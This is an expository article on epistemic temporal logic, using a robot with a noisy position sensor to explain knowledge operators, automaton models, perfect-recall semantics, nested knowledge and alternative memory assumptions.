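# Epistemic temporal logic for reasoning about what AI systems know over time

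## What it means for a system to know something over time

Epistemic temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing what an agent knows and how its knowledge changes over time. An agent here is any component or observer to which someone ascribes knowledge, such as a robot, a program, a monitor or a person. Computer scientists use these languages to state requirements on an agent's knowledge, then use algorithms to check whether a model of the system meets them.

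A recurring example in the literature is a robot that moves along a straight track with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. It starts at 0, and the environment pushes it forward by at most one position per step. The goal region is positions 2, 3 and 4. The robot's sensor may be off by one, so at position 3 it can read 2, 3 or 4. In *Theory Robot*, an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a library of machine-checked proofs, the robot's task is to halt whenever it knows that it is in the goal region. Its designer therefore needs to find out whether the robot will ever know this.

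Linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing sequences of steps, can express that the robot reaches the goal region at some point, written F goal. This formula can be true even if the robot cannot tell where it is. A logic of knowledge can express that the robot knows it is in the region, written K_r goal, but it cannot refer to earlier or later moments. Expressing the designer's question requires both operators in one formula, F K_r goal, which means that at some point the robot knows it is in the goal region.

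The order of the operators matters. In a variant where the robot never halts and the environment always eventually moves it, every possible behaviour passes through the goal region. K_r F goal is therefore true from the start, meaning that the robot knows it will be in the region at some point. But F K_r goal can still be false. Suppose the robot has no memory, and reads 2 at position 2, 4 at position 3 and 5 at position 4. A reading of 2 is compatible with positions 1, 2 and 3, a reading of 4 with 3, 4 and 5, and a reading of 5 with 4, 5 and 6. Each range includes a position outside the region, so the robot crosses the region without ever knowing that it is inside. A robot that also remembered its previous reading would know at position 3 that it was inside. The earlier reading of 2 puts it at position 3 or lower, hence at 4 or lower one step later, and the new reading of 4 puts it at 3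 or higher.

### Knowledge as truth in every situation the agent cannot tell apart

An agent knows φ in a given situation if φ is true in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces this reading back at least to Lehmann (1984) and illustrates it with Zoe, who can hear her yard but not see it. Her hen always clucks, so she can tell whether it is in the yard, and she knows that it is. Her dog never barks, so the yard sounds the same with or without it, and she does not know whether the dog is there.

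When time enters, a situation becomes a point: a trace, which is an infinite sequence of steps with the basic facts true at each, together with the number of one step. The system model determines which traces are possible. The agent's observations, and what it remembers of them, determine which points it cannot tell apart. (The satisfaction relation, which defines the truth of a formula at a point case by case, makes this exact.)

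Knowledge therefore depends on the set of possible behaviours as well as on the sensor. In the version of the robot in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), the robot halts as soon as its reading is 3 or more, and the environment cannot move it afterwards. A reading of 4 is then enough for knowledge. A sensor that may be off by one could also read 4 at position 5, but the robot never reaches position 5, because every possible reading at position 4 is at least 3 and the robot halts there at the latest.

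Someone outside the system ascribes this knowledge. Halpern and Moses believe, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), that there is no single correct account of what it means for a processor to know a fact. One account could require, for instance, that the fact appear explicitly in a designated part of the processor's storage. The account they mainly use, which epistemic temporal logic also uses, does not require this, and the processor need not be aware of what it knows or compute anything to obtain the knowledge. In the extreme case, they point out, a processor that cannot distinguish any two points still knows every fact that is true at all points of the system.

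Knowledge in this sense does not have to affect behaviour. *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)* (2016) describes a robot whose sensor reading is within 1 of its true position. Its goal region runs from 2 to 10, and it halts when the reading is at least 4. At a reading of 3, its position must be 2, 3 or 4. These are all in the goal region, so the robot knows that it could safely halt, but it carries on because the reading is below 4. The formula K_a φ is true when, given the model, a's observations rule out every case in which φ is false. It does not settle whether anything inside the agent represents φ.

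### Reading the operators

Adding an operator K_a for each agent a to linear temporal logic gives LTLK, also called KLTL or KL. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) writes it as LTL with a tilde. The temporal operators are read as follows.

| Operator | Reading | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | at the next step | X halted: at the next step the robot is at a halt |
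| F φ | at some point from now on | F goal: the robot is in the goal region now or will be later |
| G φ | always from now on | G ¬goal: the robot is outside the region now and stays outside |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ¬halted U goal: the robot does not halt before it reaches the region, and it does reach it |
| Y φ | at the previous step | Y goal: one step ago the robot was in the region |
| P φ | at some point up to now | P goal: the robot is in the region or has been there |
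| H φ | always up to now | H ¬goal: the robot has never yet been in the region |

Here, F, G, P and H all include the present step. In the philosopher Arthur Prior's tense logic, where the letters come from, they exclude it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Temporal Logic*, 1999). Y φ is false at step 1 because step 1 has no previous step.

Small changes to a formula containing K_a change what it requires. F G K_r goal means that from some point on the robot always knows that it is in the region, which is stronger than knowing it once. ¬K_r goal means that the robot does not know it is in the region, while K_r ¬goal means that it knows it is outside. An agent knows whether φ holds if K_a φ or K_a ¬φ is true. Past operators are useful because an event may be over by the time an agent can infer that it happened. Bollig's formula for fault diagnosis, G(φ → F K_a P φ), therefore uses the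 past operator P to require that whenever φ holds, agent a will eventually know that φ has held.

Knowledge operators can also be nested. In one of Bollig's examples, a system fixes a hidden fact h at the start. Agent b receives a signal at step 3 if and only if h is true, and agent a never sees the signal. At step 3, b knows whether h holds and a does not. But a knows that b knows whether h holds, because b knows it on both possible traces.

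### Basic properties of knowledge

The properties of K_a follow from how indistinguishability divides up the points of a model. Every point is indistinguishable from itself. If the agent cannot tell one point from a second, it cannot tell the second from the first, and if it also cannot tell the second from a third, it cannot tell the first from the third. Each point therefore belongs to exactly one group of mutually indistinguishable points, and the agent knows φ at a point exactly when φ is true at every point in that group.

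Since the actual point belongs to its own group, whatever the agent knows is true: K_a φ → φ. Halpern and Moses note that philosophers customarily use this property to distinguish knowledge from belief, which can be false. The agent also knows what it knows: K_a φ → K_a K_a φ. This holds because if φ is true at every point in the group, so is K_a φ. The agent also knows what it does not know: ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ. For example, when the robot without memory reads 2, it cannot exclude a point where it is at position 1. The same is true at every other point with a reading of 2, so the robot knows that it does not know it has arrived.

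Philosophers still debate whether people who know something always know that they know it. Under the present definition, this principle is a theorem, so the debate becomes about whether the definition suits a given agent.

*Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, by Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, gives two further properties for knowledge alone, which complete the axiom system that logicians call S5. An agent that knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ, and every agent knows whatever is true at all points. Together, these properties imply that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, an idealisation that no real program or person meets.

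None of these properties guarantees that knowledge lasts, because a fact can stop being true, and the agent then stops knowing it. Halpern and Moses give the example of a processor that knows its clock shows 3. When the clock shows 4, the processor no longer knows that it shows 3, because that is now false. If the processor remembers its whole history, it still knows that it used to know this.

### Origins

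The logic of knowledge and the logic of time both began in philosophy. Georg Henrik von Wright began the formal study of knowledge in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) interpreted knowledge in terms of possible worlds, the precursors of the indistinguishable points above. Arthur Prior developed tense logic from the early 1950s, largely to clarify old arguments about determinism and freedom.

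*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) proposed using temporal reasoning to verify computer programs. Earlier methods compared a program's starting state with its final state. *Time of Time* (2010) explains that these methods did not apply to operating systems and communication protocols, which ideally never end. *From Church and Prior to PSL* (Vardi, 2008) traces the idea from the logicians of the 1950s to PSL, an industry-standard language for specifying properties, in 2003.

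Sato combined the two logics in 1977, the year of Pnueli's paper, and Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi credit Sato with the first formal propositional logic of knowledge and time. Early on, researchers used the combination mainly to study distributed systems, in which separate processors cooperate by exchanging messages. In a paper that first appeared in 1984, Halpern and Moses observed that designers of such systems habitually argued in terms of knowledge, though the formal proofs of the time did not use the word "know". For example, a designer would say that once the sender receives the acknowledgement, it knows that the packet has arrived and can discard its copy.

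Halpern and Moses analyzed the coordinated attack problem in terms of knowledge. Two generals, A and B, win only if they attack together, and they communicate by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. When A's first message arrives, B knows A's plan, but A does not know that B knows it. If B sends an acknowledgement and it arrives, A knows that B knows the plan, but B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived. Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge. A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, which means having all the levels at once. Halpern and Moses proved that no exchange of messages can produce common knowledge when delivery is uncertain.

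Halpern and Vardi then organized a literature in which similar notation stood for different logics. They combined 16 sets of assumptions about the system, such as whether agents remember their past, with 6 choices of language, and determined the complexity of all 96 resulting logics. Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi published the book *Reasoning About Knowledge* in 1995.

### Classes of computational cost

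Halpern and Vardi's results concern validity, which means that a formula is true in every system of a given class. The same vocabulary is used in model checking, which means checking whether a formula holds on every trace of one given system model. Model checking has its own computational complexity.

A complexity class groups problems by how much time or memory an algorithm needs to solve them as the input grows. In model checking, the input is the system model and the formula, and n is their combined size. PTIME contains the problems that some algorithm solves within a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n³. PSPACE contains the problems that some algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Such an algorithm may run for exponentially many steps, because n bits of memory can be in 2^n different states. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory, which means 2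 raised to a polynomial in n.

The k-fold exponential classes continue the series. They limit time (k-EXPTIME) or memory (k-EXPSPACE) by a tower of k twos with a polynomial at the top, so EXPSPACE is the case k = 1 for memory. Such towers grow very quickly even when n is tiny:

| n | n² | 2^n | 2^(2^n) | 2^(2^(2^n)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 256 | about 1.2 × 10^77 |
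| 4 | 16 | 16 | 65,536 | a number with 19,729 digits |
| 5 | 25 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 | a number with about 1.3 billion digits |

A problem is nonelementary if no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time needed to solve it on all inputs. Some problems in epistemic temporal logic are nonelementary when agents remember everything they have observed and formulas can nest one agent's knowledge inside another's to any depth.

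These limits describe the worst case, and a particular model may be far easier to check. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. An EXPSPACE-complete problem therefore has no algorithm that uses only polynomial memory on every input.

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however much time and memory it has. The classic example is validity in first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists". Hilbert and Ackermann posed this decision problem in 1928, and Church and Turing showed in 1936 that it has no solution (Vardi 2025, *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*). A computer can still search through all possible proofs and will eventually confirm any valid sentence, but on some invalid sentences the search runs forever. For some logics of knowledge and time,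 even a search that eventually confirms every valid sentence is impossible.

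## Modelling the system and deciding when a formula is true

Checking a formula such as F K_r goal requires specifying which traces are possible and which part of each step the robot sees. A definition with one clause per operator then determines whether each LTLK formula is true at each point.

### A finite automaton for the possible traces

Let AP be a finite set of atomic propositions, the basic facts that can be true or false at a step. A letter is a subset of AP containing the facts that are true at one step. A trace w = σ₁σ₂σ₃… has one letter σ_k for each step k.

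The system model M is a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that reads infinite sequences. It has a finite set of states, one of which is initial and some of which are accepting. Each transition between states is labelled with a letter. A run starts in the initial state and follows one transition per step, and it is accepting if it visits accepting states infinitely often. L(M) is the set of traces of accepting runs.

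We can build such a model for the robot on its track. *Verified Synthesis of Knowledge-Based Programs in Finite Synchronous Environments* (Gammie, 2025), which documents the robot in the Archive of Formal Proofs, ends the track at position 5. A robot that has reached 5 can never return to the goal region, so a longer track would not affect when it should stop. The robot still starts at 0, the sensor is still off by at most one, and the goal region is unchanged. At each step the robot stays where it is or moves up by one, except at 5, where it always stays. The sensor readings also run from 0 to 5.

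Gammie's robot halts when it knows that it is in the goal region, which makes its model circular. The robot's actions depend on its knowledge, its knowledge depends on which traces are possible, and the possible traces depend on its actions. Gammie resolves this by building the traces one step at a time. Because the robot knows how many steps have passed, its knowledge of its position after n steps depends only on the traces of length n, which determine its next action. The problem doesn't arise for a robot that only observes and never halts, and a single automaton describes such a robot from the outset.

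This automaton needs 13 propositions: at0 to at5 for the true position, read0 to read5 for the sensor reading, and goal. It has seven states, one for each position and an initial state. Each transition into a position is labelled with a letter containing that position, a possible reading and, for positions 2, 3 and 4, goal. The initial state leads only to position 0, so the robot is at 0 at step 1. Positions 0 and 5 allow two readings each and the others three, so the automaton has 32 transitions and uses 16 of the 8,192 subsets of AP as letters.

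The accepting states determine what can happen in the long run. If all seven states are accepting, the robot may stay at 0 forever, and F goal is false on that trace. If only position 5 is accepting, L(M) contains exactly the traces on which the robot eventually reaches 5, and F goal is true on all of them. The sensor is the same in both models, but the robot in the second model knows at step 1 that it will be in the goal region at some point, and the robot in the first does not.

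The opposite extreme is an automaton with a single accepting state and a loop for every subset of AP. Bollig identifies this with classical runtime monitoring, where the observer has no prior information about the system. A reading of 3 would then be compatible with every position, since any combination of facts can occur at any step. An agent can infer things about hidden facts only from the traces that the model excludes.

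### What the agent sees

Each agent a has a set AP_a of visible propositions. It observes a letter σ as obs_a(σ) = σ ∩ AP_a, and a sequence of letters as the sequence of these observations. For the robot, AP_r contains read0 to read5. When the robot is at position 2 and the sensor gives 3, the letter is {at2, goal, read3} and the robot observes {read3}.

The robot sees its reading perfectly. The transitions of M represent the sensor's error by allowing readings of 1, 2 and 3 at position 2. Other kinds of noise can be modelled the same way, with a visible proposition for the signal, a hidden one for the fact, and transitions for the pairs of signal and fact that can occur together.

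The observation function is independent of the automaton, so changing it affects only what agents know. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) uses the same structure for two hiring systems. In each round, an applicant gets an offer if their job and gender match the recruiter's preferences. The applicant sees these preferences after the round in the first system, but sees only whether they got an offer in the second. Every formula without a knowledge operator has the same truth value in both systems. But after a rejection, the applicant in the second system knows only that their job, gender or both didn't match.

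Write w[1..k] for the first k letters of w. Agent a cannot tell two traces w and w' apart at step k if it has made the same observations on both up to that step:

(w, k) ∼_a (w', k) if and only if obs_a(w[1..k]) = obs_a(w'[1..k])

This is synchronous perfect recall. The agent compares only points with the same step number, so it always knows how many steps have passed. A step at which only hidden facts are true gives an empty observation, but it still counts as a step. The agent also compares the whole sequence of observations so far, so it remembers every one. If agent a can tell two traces apart at step k, it can do so at every later step, so a group of indistinguishable traces can split over time but never merge with another. Two traces with the same past are indistinguishable at k even if they continue differently. Other memory assumptions change only this definition.

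### Interpreted systems and Kripke structures

Much of the literature starts from interpreted systems instead of automata. Halpern and colleagues define a run as a function that gives a local state for every agent and a state for the environment at each time 0, 1, 2 and so on. The environment's state covers what the agents' states leave out, such as messages in transit. An interpreted system is a set of runs together with the truth values of the basic facts at each point. An agent cannot tell two points apart if its local state is the same at both.

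Every system model M with its observation functions gives an interpreted system. Each trace w in L(M) becomes a run, with step k at time k − 1. The local state of agent a at step k is the observation sequence obs_a(w[1..k]), and the environment's state is w[1..k]. An agent's local states are equal exactly when its observation sequences are equal, so it knows the same things under both definitions. The observation sequences keep growing, so there are infinitely many local states, and M is a finite description of them. Interpreted systems are more general, since a local state can hold less than the full observation sequence.

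A Kripke structure labels its states instead of its transitions, and every infinite path from an initial state counts as possible. Finkbeiner and Siber's hiring systems are Kripke structures in which each agent sees certain propositions. Other papers give each agent an equivalence relation on states, and the agent sees only which class the current state belongs to. Bollig, Függer and colleagues point out in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (2026) that each kind of observation can encode the other with a polynomial increase in size. One can replace an equivalence on states with visible propositions by numbering the classes in binary and adding a visible proposition for each digit. In the other direction, one stores the last letter in the state and makes two states equivalent if the visible parts of their letters agree. For the robot, this gives 16 states,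 one for each possible pair of position and reading, grouped by reading into six classes.

A Kripke structure has no accepting states, so the formula must express the acceptance condition. Bollig and colleagues add a proposition acc that is true at accepting states, so that G F acc holds exactly on the accepted paths. They then replace the whole formula φ by G F acc → φ, and every K_a ψ inside it by K_a(G F acc → ψ). The second replacement is necessary because K_a also ranges over paths. For example, suppose the robot's only accepting position is 5. Without the condition inside K_r, the path that stays at 0 forever would count as possible, and K_r F goal would be false at step 1. No agent may see acc, because a robot that saw it could tell position 5 from position 4.

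### When a formula is true

The formulas of LTLK follow this grammar, where p is a proposition in AP and a is an agent:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ | Y φ | φ S φ | K_a φ

The operator S, "since", is the past counterpart of U. The satisfaction relation M, w, k ⊨ φ means that φ is true at step k of trace w in model M, where w is in L(M) and k is at least 1.

| Formula | It is true at step k of w if and only if |
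|---|---|
| p | p is in σ_k |
| ¬φ | φ is not true at step k of w |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ are both true at step k of w |
| X φ | φ is true at step k + 1 of w |
| φ U ψ | for some j ≥ k, ψ is true at step j of w and φ is true at every step i with k ≤ i < j |
| Y φ | k > 1 and φ is true at step k − 1 of w |
| φ S ψ | for some j with 1 ≤ j ≤ k, ψ is true at step j of w and φ is true at every step i with j < i ≤ k |
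| K_a φ | φ is true at step k of every w' in L(M) with (w, k) ∼_a (w', k) |

Every clause except the last involves only the trace w. Evaluating K_a φ requires checking other traces of the model, which is why M appears in the relation.

The remaining operators are abbreviations. F φ stands for true U φ, and G φ stands for ¬F ¬φ. P φ stands for true S φ, and H φ stands for ¬P ¬φ. Bollig also writes W_a φ for K_a φ ∨ K_a ¬φ, which means that a knows whether φ holds. The formula ¬K_a ¬φ means that a considers φ possible.

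Bollig's grammar omits X and Y and uses strict versions of "until" and "since", which ignore the present step. Strict until, φ U⁺ ψ, requires ψ at some later step and φ at every step strictly in between. X φ can then be written as false U⁺ φ, because no step can satisfy "false", so φ must hold at the very next step. The ordinary φ U ψ is ψ ∨ (φ ∧ (φ U⁺ ψ)). The two grammars therefore express the same properties, but a formula that looks the same in two papers can have different meanings.

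A model satisfies a formula, written M ⊨ φ, if φ is true at step 1 of every trace in L(M). A model may satisfy neither a formula nor its negation. If all seven states of the robot's automaton are accepting, some traces reach the goal region and others do not, so neither F goal nor ¬F goal holds in the model. An automaton with no accepting run satisfies every formula, including contradictions, so it is worth checking that L(M) is not empty before trusting a successful result.

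Putting a knowledge operator in front of the whole formula does not change the result of the check, because M ⊨ φ if and only if M ⊨ K_a φ. If φ is true at step 1 of every trace, it is true on all the traces that agent a cannot tell apart at step 1, so a knows φ. Conversely, if a knows φ, then φ is true. The operator can change the result only when it appears deeper inside the formula, as in F K_r goal.

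### Truth relative to a sequence of observations

The definition of K_a φ refers to the actual trace w, which the agent never sees in full. Bollig therefore adds a second relation that refers only to observations. Let u be a sequence of k observations that agent a can make in M. Then M, u ⊨_a φ means that φ is true at step k of every trace w in L(M) with obs_a(w[1..k]) = u.

The two definitions coincide. If w is in L(M) and u = obs_a(w[1..k]), then

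M, u ⊨_a φ if and only if M, w, k ⊨ K_a φ

For the proof, suppose first that M, u ⊨_a φ, and take any w' in L(M) with (w, k) ∼_a (w', k). By the definition of ∼_a, obs_a(w'[1..k]) = obs_a(w[1..k]) = u, so φ is true at step k of w'. Since w' was arbitrary, K_a φ is true at step k of w. Conversely, suppose that K_a φ is true at step k of w, and take any w' in L(M) with obs_a(w'[1..k]) = u. Then (w, k) ∼_a (w', k), so φ is true at step k of w'. Since w' was arbitrary, M, u ⊨_a φ.

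So whether the agent knows φ depends only on its observations. A monitor that has the model and receives the same observations can therefore compute the answer while the system runs.

The definition covers only sequences that some trace in L(M) can produce. For any other sequence there would be no traces to check, so every formula would be true. For example, the robot cannot read 0 and then 3, because at step 2 its position is at most 1 and its reading at most 2. If a real robot produced these readings, the model would be wrong, and conclusions drawn from it about the robot's position could not be trusted. The automata that Gammie's algorithm produces treat such readings as errors.

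In *A Program Refinement Framework Supporting Reasoning about Knowledge and Time*, Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Moses (2000) describe knowledge in terms of tests that an agent can carry out. Such a test must have the same result at any two points that the agent cannot tell apart. The agent knows φ if some such test is positive now and φ is true at every point where the test is positive. This agrees with the definition above, since "my observations so far are u" is such a test. They are interested in tests because determining exactly what an agent knows can take a great deal of computation. In practice, it is often enough to use a test that takes less computation and is positive only when φ is true, even if it is sometimes negative when the agent could know φ.

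### The robot works out where it is

Suppose the robot's first six readings are 0, 2, 3, 2, 4 and 5. A position is compatible with these readings if some trace with the same readings ends there.

| Step | Reading | Positions that allow this reading | Positions compatible with all readings so far | K_r goal | K_r P goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | false | false |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | false | false |
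| 3 | 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2 | true | true |
| 4 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 | true | true |
| 5 | 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4 | true | true |
| 6 | 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | false | true |

At step 2 the robot can be no further than position 1, and a reading of 2 excludes 0, so it is at 1. By the same reasoning it is at 2 at step 3. At step 4 it has stayed at 2 or moved to 3, and a reading of 2 allows both. The only position histories compatible with the readings are 0, 1, 2, 2 and 0, 1, 2, 3. Both end in the goal region, so K_r goal is true. The reading at step 4 alone would not make K_r goal true, because it also allows position 1.

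At step 6, four histories remain: (0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4), (0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4), (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4) and (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5). The last one ends outside the goal region, so the robot no longer knows that it is inside. But it knows that it has been inside, because all four histories pass through position 2 at step 3.

The first two histories end at the same position but differ at step 4, where the robot is at 2 in one and at 3 in the other. The current positions in the table are therefore enough to evaluate K_r goal, but not a formula about the past such as K_r Y Y at2. (An algorithm that evaluates such formulas has to store more than the current state.)

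The robot can also learn from later readings where it was. If the reading at step 5 were 5 instead of 4, the robot would have to be at position 4, and so at 3 one step earlier. At step 5 it would know that it had been at 3, although it did not know this at step 4. K_r P at3 would be true and P K_r at3 false, because the robot never knew that it was at 3 while it was there.

Examples of this kind come from research on robot motion planning. In *Towards knowledge-level analysis of motion planning* (1993), Brafman, Latombe and Shoham considered robots with uncertain movement and sensors, and asked when a robot has a sound and complete termination condition, a test on its observations that determines when it stops. The test is sound if the robot stops only in the goal region, and complete if it is certain to stop there. Brafman, Latombe, Moses and Shoham characterized the best possible sound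 conditions in *Knowledge as a Tool in Motion Planning and Uncertainty* (1994). Gammie takes the robot on the number line from the 1995 book *Reasoning About Knowledge*.

For a robot that only watches until it stops, a sound and complete termination condition exists if and only if the LTLK formula F K_r goal is true on every trace. Suppose such a condition exists and holds after the readings u. It then holds on every trace with these readings, and because it is sound, the robot is in the goal region on all of them. So the robot knows it is in the goal region, and because the condition is complete, this happens at some point on every trace. Conversely, if F K_r goal is true on every trace, the robot can use K_r goal as the termination condition, because the truth of K_r goal depends only on the readings.

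When only position 5 is accepting, so that the robot always reaches the end of the track, it does have such a test. It must pass through 4 on its way to 5, so there is a first step at which 4 is compatible with the readings so far. Position 5 is not yet compatible at that step, because to be at 5 the robot would have had to be at 4 or 5 one step earlier. A reading that allows position 4 is at least 3, which excludes positions below 2. All the compatible positions are therefore in the goal region, so the robot knows it is there. Gammie's results agree with this. The program his algorithm finds for a robot with perfect recall halts for good once the robot knows it has arrived, and never overshoots.

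### Knowledge of the past is permanent

The robot still knew at step 6 that it had been in the goal region. This is an instance of a general theorem, which Bollig calls non-forgetting. Under synchronous perfect recall, K_a φ → G K_a P φ is true at every point of every model. If an agent knows φ now, from now on it always knows that φ is true or has been true.

To prove it, suppose that K_a φ is true at step k of w, and let ℓ be any step with ℓ ≥ k. Take any w' in L(M) that a cannot tell apart from w at step ℓ, so that

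obs_a(w[1..ℓ]) = obs_a(w'[1..ℓ])

The first k observations on the two traces are then also equal, so (w, k) ∼_a (w', k). Since a knows φ at step k of w, φ is true at step k of w'. Step k is not later than ℓ, so P φ is true at step ℓ of w'. This holds for every such w' and every ℓ ≥ k, so K_a P φ is true at every step of w from k on. The proof uses memory only to infer equal observations up to k from equal observations up to ℓ.

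The theorem does not extend to K_a φ → G K_a φ. An agent with perfect recall can lose its knowledge of φ even while φ remains true. At step 4 the robot knows that it is in the goal region, but at step 6 it does not. If its actual positions are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, goal remains true from step 4 to step 6. The robot has forgotten nothing, but it cannot rule out that it has moved to 5.

Knowledge of φ lasts if φ, once true, stays true on every trace of the model. For example, a robot that knows it is at 5 will always know it, since it cannot leave. Facts of the form P φ stay true once they are true in every model. Bollig and colleagues note that this is useful for fault detection, because an observer that knows a fault has occurred never stops knowing it.

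Halpern and colleagues capture the effect of memory in a single axiom, K_a X φ → X K_a φ. If an agent knows that φ will be true at the next step, it will know φ at that step. For formulas with X, U and K_a, adding this axiom to the usual axioms for knowledge and time is enough to derive every formula that is valid under synchronous perfect recall. The converse, X K_a φ → K_a X φ, would mean that the agent never learns anything from a new observation. It fails for the robot, which knows at step 2 that it is at position 1 but did not know at step 1 that it would be there.

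Another of their formulas, K_a G φ → G K_a φ, gives a shorter proof of non-forgetting. If φ is true at some point, G P φ is also true there. An agent that knows φ therefore knows G P φ, and by the formula, G K_a P φ is true.

### Knowing that another agent knows

When knowledge operators are nested, the inner one has to be evaluated on every trace that the outer agent considers possible, including traces that are not the actual one. Bollig's example with the hidden fact h needs only two traces:

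- w₀ = ∅ {t} ∅ ∅ ∅ …
- w₁ = {h} {h, t} {h, s} ∅ ∅ …

Agent a sees only t, and agent b sees only the signal s. Neither sees h, which is true at the first three steps of w₁ and at no step of w₀. Bollig's formula for what the two agents know at step 3 is X X (K_a W_b h ∧ ¬W_a h).

Agent b's observations up to step 3 are ∅, ∅, ∅ on w₀ and ∅, ∅, {s} on w₁, so b can tell the two traces apart. It knows h on w₁ and ¬h on w₀, so W_b h is true on both. Agent a observes ∅, {t}, ∅ on both traces, so it cannot tell them apart. Since W_b h is true on both, K_a W_b h is true. But h is true on w₁ and false on w₀, so a knows neither h nor ¬h, and W_a h is false. The formula therefore holds in the model.

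Agent a can reason about b in this way because K_a ranges over the traces of M, which amounts to assuming that a knows how the system works. The result is different one step earlier, at step 2, because b has observed ∅, ∅ on both traces. Agent b therefore does not yet know whether h holds, and a knows that b does not know.

At step 4, h is false on both traces, so a knows that h is false. The formula K_a W_b h ∧ ¬W_a h is no longer true, even though a has learned nothing about whether h was true earlier. The formula must use P h instead of h to express that the earlier value stays hidden from a. The formula K_a W_b P h ∧ ¬W_a P h is true at step 3 and every later step, on both traces.

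## Choosing what the agent remembers

Under synchronous perfect recall, an agent has a complete log of its observations. This fits an eavesdropper who records all the traffic on a network, but not a controller that reacts only to its latest sensor reading. Anyone who specifies a system therefore has to choose what each agent remembers. In the logic, this choice affects only the relation ∼_a.

Some agents lose track of time, so they may be unable to tell apart points with different step numbers. To cover them, the clause for knowledge needs a second step number, k':

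K_a φ is true at step k of w if and only if φ is true at step k' of every w' in L(M) with (w, k) ∼_a (w', k').

### Relations for different kinds of memory

Let σ_k be the letter at step k of w, and σ'_k' the letter at step k' of w'.

| Assumption | (w, k) ∼_a (w', k') if and only if |
|---|---|
| Observational | obs_a(σ_k) = obs_a(σ'_k') |
| Clock | k = k' and obs_a(σ_k) = obs_a(σ'_k') |
| Window of n | the last n observations are the same at both points (all of them, if there have been fewer than n) |
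| Finite-state memory | the current observation is the same at both points, and so is the state of a's memory |
| Asynchronous perfect recall | reduce(obs_a(w[1..k])) = reduce(obs_a(w'[1..k'])) |
| Synchronous perfect recall | obs_a(w[1..k]) = obs_a(w'[1..k']) |

The function reduce, from Huang and van der Meyden's *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, replaces each block of identical consecutive observations with a single copy, so reduce(xxyyxxx) = xyx. An agent with asynchronous perfect recall remembers the order of its observations, but not how long each one lasted.

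Synchronous perfect recall is the finest of these relations. If an agent with a full log cannot tell two points apart, neither can an agent with any of the other kinds of memory. The observational relation is the coarsest, because every other relation also requires equal current observations. A window of 1 is the same as observational semantics.

### The robot under each assumption

The robot on the track from 0 to 5 again reads 0, 2, 3, 2, 4 and 5. The table lists the positions the robot considers possible at each step.

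| Step | Reading | Observational | Clock | Window of 2 | Asynchronous perfect recall | Synchronous perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |

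At step 4, synchronous perfect recall leaves positions 2 and 3 possible, so the robot knows that it is in the goal region. Under clock and observational semantics, position 1 is also possible, so the robot does not know this. The previous reading, 3, rules out position 1. Clock and observational semantics do not retain that reading, but a window of two readings does.

A clock helps when a high reading comes early. If the reading at step 4 were 4 instead of 2, the robot would consider positions 3, 4 and 5 possible under observational semantics. With a clock, it could rule out 4 and 5, because it would have had time for at most three moves, and so it would know that it was in the goal region. From step 6 on, the robot has had time to reach any position, so the clock no longer helps to locate it.

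With asynchronous perfect recall, the robot cannot tell how long a reading has lasted. At step 5 it considers position 5 possible, because it could have moved there while the sensor kept reading 4. A robot with a clock rules this out, but at step 4 it knew less than the asynchronous robot, so neither kind of memory is better in general.

### Which systems each assumption fits

Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden, in *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time*, consider perfect recall most appropriate for security analyses and for deriving protocols that make optimal use of information. They describe the observational and clock semantics as closer to how systems are implemented.

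Observational semantics suits a program that tests only its current input. Under this semantics, K_a φ has the same truth value at all points where the agent has the same observation, so a condition on the current input can always replace it. In an example from *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)*, a robot has to halt once it knows that its position is at least 2. The robot can halt when the sensor reads 2 if the sensor is exact, but if the sensor may be off by one, the robot halts when it reads 3, 4 or 5. Clock semantics suits a program that tests only its current input and a round counter.

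Asynchronous perfect recall suits processes without a common clock, which detect an event only when their own observation changes. A window suits a component with a fixed-size buffer and roughly describes a language model that can read only a limited stretch of text. If the agent's code is available, a finite-state memory can describe exactly what the code stores.

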